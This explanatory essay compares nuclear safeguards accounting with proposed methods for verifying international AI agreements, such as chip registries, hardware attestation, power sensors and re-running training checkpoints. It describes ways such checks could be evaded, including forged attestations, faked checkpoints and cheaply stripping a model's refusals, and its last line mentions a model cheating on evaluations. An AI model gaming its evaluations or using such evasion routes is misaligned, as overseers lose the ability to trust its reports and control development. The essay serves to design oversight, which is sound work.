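A developer that trained a model in secret would still need thousands of chips and enough electricity to run them, and inspectors could look for both even if nobody at the company talked. People who want to check AI development this way often use nuclear safeguards as an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has compared states' declarations with physical measurements since the 1960s. Its chemists once caught a state lying about its plutonium, but inspectors also missed weapons work in buildings next to a site they visited regularly.

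### Balancing a plutonium account

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. The plant operator does the first weighing, so the accounts begin as a self-report. The operator takes stock at intervals, and inspectors compare the result with the books. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

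A store of complete fuel assemblies should have no discrepancy, because inspectors can count the assemblies. A plant that processes powders or liquids almost always has one, because every measurement is slightly wrong.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 60 kg, receives 400 kg, ships out 395 kg and ends with 62 kg. It should have 65 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA expects the error in this kind of plant's material balance to have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, which on 400 kg is 2 kg. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall of 3 kg or more about 7 per cent of the time. Inspectors should ask about a shortfall this size, but it is weak evidence of theft.

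Suppose they investigate only shortfalls above two standard deviations. The table compares the fuel plant with a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The last row applies if 8 kg has gone missing. The IAEA calls this a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

| | Fuel plant | Reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
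| Plutonium handled in a year | 400 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Expected error | 0.5% | 1% |
| One standard deviation | 2 kg | 80 kg |
| Shortfall that triggers an investigation | 4 kg | 160 kg |
| Chance of an investigation if nothing is missing | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance of an investigation if 8 kg is missing | 98% | 2.9% |

At the reprocessing plant, the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, hardly changes the chance of an investigation. Balancing the account every month would raise the chance of noticing a sudden loss of that size to about 21 per cent, but a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month could still hide the thefts in the measurement error.

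Inspectors therefore don't rely on the accounts alone. They choose items at random, using the sampling formula described earlier, then weigh them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. They also test the operator's instruments. An operator who is cheating might substitute dummy fuel or borrow material from another plant until the inspection is over, so inspectors need to measure the contents of containers as well as count them.

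Once inspectors have measured an item, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, or point a tamper-resistant camera at it. If the seal is intact a year later, they need not measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". This is only as reliable as the first measurement. If inspectors mistook dummy fuel for real fuel before sealing the container, checking the seal later will not reveal the mistake.

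The IAEA also compares the exports each state reports with the imports reported by the receiving states. This gives it a second record that the exporter does not control. But this comparison cannot reveal uranium that a state mined and processed at home without declaring it.

### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

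Plutonium-241 turns into americium at a rate of about 5 per cent a year. Separating plutonium during reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the traces should have been the same age. The chemists instead found signs of separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same reprocessing.

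These measurements were strong evidence because North Korea could not easily have faked them. Its officials could rewrite a ledger, but they probably did not know how much the chemists could learn from specks of dust. But the chemists could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing, because a trace from a 10-gram batch looks the same as one from a 10-kilogram batch.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. The United States had supplied satellite photographs of both, and one appeared to have been disguised. North Korea refused the inspection, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The next year it unloaded its reactor's fuel so quickly and in such disorder that inspectors lost their best chance of reconstructing the reactor's history. The inspectors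 had shown that the declaration was false, but they could not make North Korea correct it.

### Iraq in 1991 and the search for undeclared work

Iraq had also joined the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA regularly inspected its declared uranium at the Tuwaitha research centre and found all of it there. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on an undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

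After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks driving away with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. Earlier inspections had correctly verified what Iraq declared. They missed the enrichment programme because the IAEA had mostly inspected only declared material and places, so more accurate measurements would not have helped.

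In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to test whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can accept in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take swabs.

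IAEA analysts decide where to look by working out the routes by which a state could get material for a bomb. One route might start with declared used fuel, continue with secret reprocessing and end with conversion to metal at a hidden workshop. Each step needs equipment, buildings and specialists, and analysts compare what they know of these with the declaration. If a state has imported more special pumps than its declared activities seem to need, it may have to explain them even if it has hidden its uranium.

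If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion in 1999. The conclusion is a judgement based on evidence from many sources, and it cannot be given a margin of error as a plutonium account can. The protocol also does not help with a state that declines to accept it.

### Missing proof in Iraq before 2003

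Iraq told UN inspectors that it had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991. It had no witnesses and few usable records, so it could not prove how much it had destroyed. It had also lied repeatedly, denying until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons.

An Iraqi air force document produced one of the largest gaps. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document put the number at 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council in February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that he could not rule out the possibility either. American and British leaders treated such gaps, together with intelligence that later proved wrong, as evidence that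 Iraq still had the weapons.

Iraq's lack of proof that it had destroyed its weapons was weak evidence that it had kept them. Suppose an official thought it equally likely that Iraq had kept the weapons or destroyed them. If Iraq had kept them, it would certainly have had no proof of destruction. If it had destroyed them secretly, as it claimed, there might have been a 90 per cent chance that it had no adequate proof. On those figures, the missing proof raises the chance that the weapons existed only from 50 to about 53 per cent. The chance would rise to 91 per cent if a country that had disarmed would lack proof only one time in ten.

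Milgrom's advice to assume the worst about silence works when the overseer knows that the silent party has the evidence. Iraq's position was closer to the one Dye described, in which a party may have no evidence to show.

UN inspectors were absent from Iraq from December 1998 to November 2002. After they returned, they made more than 700 inspections in under four months and found some banned missiles but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group found only some old chemical munitions, and reported in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

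An overseer can avoid this mistake by treating bad records as an offence in their own right. She can then penalise a party for failing to account for 6,500 bombs without claiming to know that the bombs exist.

### Lost monitoring in Iran

The IAEA had a good, up-to-date account of Iran's uranium until June 2025. On 12 June its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing for years to co-operate fully over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) recounts that inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the visit never happened. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

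Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian translation of an IAEA report, describes what followed. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November.

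Access had partly recovered before then. The agency's head told its board on 19 November that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Another war broke out on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month.

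The most worrying material is a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which the IAEA put at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. At that enrichment it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. This is roughly ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that a state with tested facilities could turn such material into metal bomb parts within one to three weeks. Bombing may have made that conversion much harder for Iran, but a gap in monitoring of well over a year is far too long for timely warning.

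The Korea Times (2026) quoted an IAEA report calling verification "long overdue" and describing a loss of continuity of knowledge. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This is not a finding that Iran had done so, and the IAEA has so far distinguished between the two more carefully than governments did over Iraq.

Iran says the gap in inspectors' knowledge is not its fault. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian diplomat quoted by Dawn in June, argued that the ambiguity arose only after Israel and the United States had attacked sites under safeguards, and that Iran should not have to bear the consequences of insecurity its attackers had created. That is a serious argument about blame, and it may explain why Iran is reluctant to reveal where its uranium is, but it does not give inspectors the information they lack.

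If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium remains. If they find 400 kg, they will have to work out whether the other 41 kg is under rubble, listed under another heading in Iran's records, or somewhere else. They cannot use any seal or camera removed in 2025 to find out.

### Accounting for computing power

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) started from an IAEA framework when they asked how rival states could check each other's AI development. The research organisation RAND released their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, in July 2025, before formal peer review. The paper covers work that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, enough to train a frontier model or run one for a mass audience.

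An overseer would have to establish four things:

- The monitored party really did the computing it declared.
- The declared models, data and code meet the agreed rules.
- Its known data centres did no other large job.
- It has no hidden data centres.

The first two concern correctness, and the last two concern completeness. A violator will exploit whichever of the four the overseer checks least well, like the factory that hides everything in the one building inspectors may not enter.

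Baker and colleagues call a set of methods a "layer" if it could, when fully working, check all four. They describe six layers: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers would share some tools, including declarations and secure computers for testing. The table shows what each main tool could do.

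| Tool | Claim it tests | What the overseer must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential declarations | None alone; they supply the claims to test | The technology that protects the secrets | Some reporting laws exist; the full version is a proposal |
| Chip registry | There are no large hidden data centres | Chipmakers' production records | Proposal |
| Hardware attestation | The chips ran the declared work and nothing else large | The chip's design, its manufacture and its resistance to tampering | Limited versions exist |
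| Cable taps and power sensors | Known data centres did no large undeclared job | The devices, and the estimate of what the declared work should require | Proposal |
| Clusters trusted by both sides | The declared models pass the agreed tests | The overseer's chips and both sides' guards | Proposal |
| Re-running sampled work | The declared work produced the declared model | The saved records and the tests for forgery | Research methods exist |
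| Human sources | All four | The source's honesty and knowledge | In use elsewhere, including in arms control |

### Declaring and counting chips

States would have to declare who owns large groups of AI chips and what the owners use them for. The declarations would cover the models, their training data and their code. No company would hand these to a rival country, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them inside protected computers that would give the overseer only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail".

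Simpler declarations have a precedent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described American rules under which companies notified the government of large data centres and frontier training runs. He hoped the notifications would develop into regular usage reports and audits. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rules. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require reports about models and their risks, but not a full account of a company's computing.

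A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. This could work well because a large violation requires many chips. Suppose a registry lists 2 million chips and a state has moved 5,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors who asked to see about 1,200 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing.

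That calculation assumes the state cannot bring a chip back in time for the visit or present another chip under the same number. Nuclear inspectors worry about similar tactics, borrowing and dummy fuel, so each chip would need an identity that is hard to forge. The registry would also have to include every chip. Belfield points out that only one to three companies worldwide carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control lists each have between six and 59 manufacturers. An overseer could therefore check the registry against a few factories' production records. She would still have trouble tracing chips sold before the registry began, and a state with its own chip factory could leave some of its output off the list.

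No such registry exists. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it had built optional software to help customers locate their chips. The software could become part of a registry, but an owner with something to hide would not install it voluntarily.

### Chips that report on themselves

A chip with hardware attestation produces a digitally signed record of the software it ran, whereas the formal statements that OpenAI can give Apollo come from people at the company. The system depends on secure boot, which is meant to ensure that the chip starts only with approved basic software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a key the owner cannot read. The overseer could then check that a model came from the declared code and data.

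Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most detailed view of what chips do. Several chipmakers already sell or plan chips with related features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. Nobody has shown that the features can withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to cheat.

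The security record of this kind of technology is discouraging so far. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, which let them steal the keys and forge attestations, including ones for work on Nvidia's chips. Companies often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

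### Measuring from outside the chip

Separate devices would be easier to secure, because engineers could design them only for checking. One such device, a tap, could record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. The best taps would require redesigned networking equipment, and they would reveal little if the data were encrypted and the owner withheld the key.

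Power sensors would allow something like a material balance. Inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips did, subtract the declared work and ask about the remainder. But the margin of error could hide undeclared work, just as it can hide missing material in a reprocessing plant. If a company runs 100,000 chips and inspectors can estimate their total work to within 5 per cent, that margin could conceal 5,000 chips working on an undeclared model. In Baker and colleagues' terms, this would already be a large-scale violation.

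An overseer could check the declared work itself by re-running parts of it. During training, the developer would save a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. The overseer would pick some intervals at random, re-run the work from the earlier checkpoint and see whether the result approximately matched the later one. If the developer had misreported 20 of 1,000 intervals, re-running about 140 would probably catch at least one and would take roughly a seventh of the original computing.

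Large training runs are hard to repeat exactly, so the match can only be approximate, and a dishonest developer might exploit the tolerance. Researchers have found ways to construct convincing checkpoints for training that never took place, and others have proposed tests to detect these fakes. Even a perfect match would not show whether the developer had trained a second model elsewhere.

The re-running would need a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues imagine a small cluster of chips that the overseer supplies and operates, inside a building where the monitored party controls what leaves. This arrangement could assure the overseer that the tests ran properly and the monitored party that nobody took its model. The same cluster could run safety evaluations. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building such clusters among the challenges to solve, and found that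 little or no work was being done on most of the specific technical problems.

The checks that AI companies accepted in autumn 2026 rely on people, and none of the published terms mention instruments attached to chips. In September, state lawmakers requested a pact on the pace of development. If the companies signed it soon, its verifiers would probably have to start with human sources too.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

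Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new hardware, and they can reveal things that nobody thought to measure. Large projects are also hard to keep secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. If each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of 200 will do so. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

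AI may reduce the number of human accomplices a violator needs by doing more of the engineering, though the violator would still need people to build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a whistleblower does not have to attract attention by asking for one. They also discuss better lie detectors but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

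National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the monitored party's permission. Satellite photographs helped the IAEA in North Korea. But before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile biological weapons laboratories was false. Intelligence is most useful when inspectors can use it to decide where to look and then check for themselves.

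All these methods will sometimes produce ambiguous results, such as a power reading that is slightly too high. Baker and colleagues propose responding first with a request for an explanation, then with a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the data centre. They also note that an agreement could define refusing to co-operate as a procedural violation. Inspectors could then respond to a missing log without having to prove that it concealed a forbidden model.

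### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

The comparison is strongest for rules about quantity. If states agreed to cap the computing used to train any one model, inspectors could count chips and measure how much computing they do, much as nuclear inspectors count and weigh uranium. The data centres used for the largest training runs would also be hard to hide. Belfield expected those runs to need as much as 5 gigawatts of electricity in 2030, comparable to the output of the largest nuclear power plants.

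The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1990, but better algorithms let AI developers get the same ability from less computing each year, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could block a given level of ability for ever, and suggest using verification to gain time to prepare defences.

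A model can also be copied, which leaves the original in place and nothing missing from the inventory, whereas a good enough scale would detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium from a plant. Someone who stole a copy of a model would still need many chips to run it for millions of users, but perhaps not to use it for a single attack.

Computing also leaves no residue like americium. In 1992, the chemists measured americium in North Korea's plutonium to date work that the country had not declared. A chip used in March to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to forecast the weather. If the sensors were switched off that month, inspectors might never find out which the chip had done, unless they found the model or somebody told them.

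The largest difference is that even a complete and accurate record of computing would not show whether a model is safe. A developer could train a model with 10^26 operations, then use a little more computing to remove one copy's refusals to help with weapons. The extra work would be far too small for a power sensor to detect. The computing records for the original and the altered copy would be nearly identical, but the altered copy would be much more dangerous.

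To tell them apart, the overseer has to test the models themselves. Hardware could help her confirm that she is testing the same model the company uses, which would be much better than taking the company's word for it. She would still depend on the quality of the test. Plutonium inspectors have a well-defined unit, the kilogram, whereas evaluators got three very different figures for the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how they counted its cheating.
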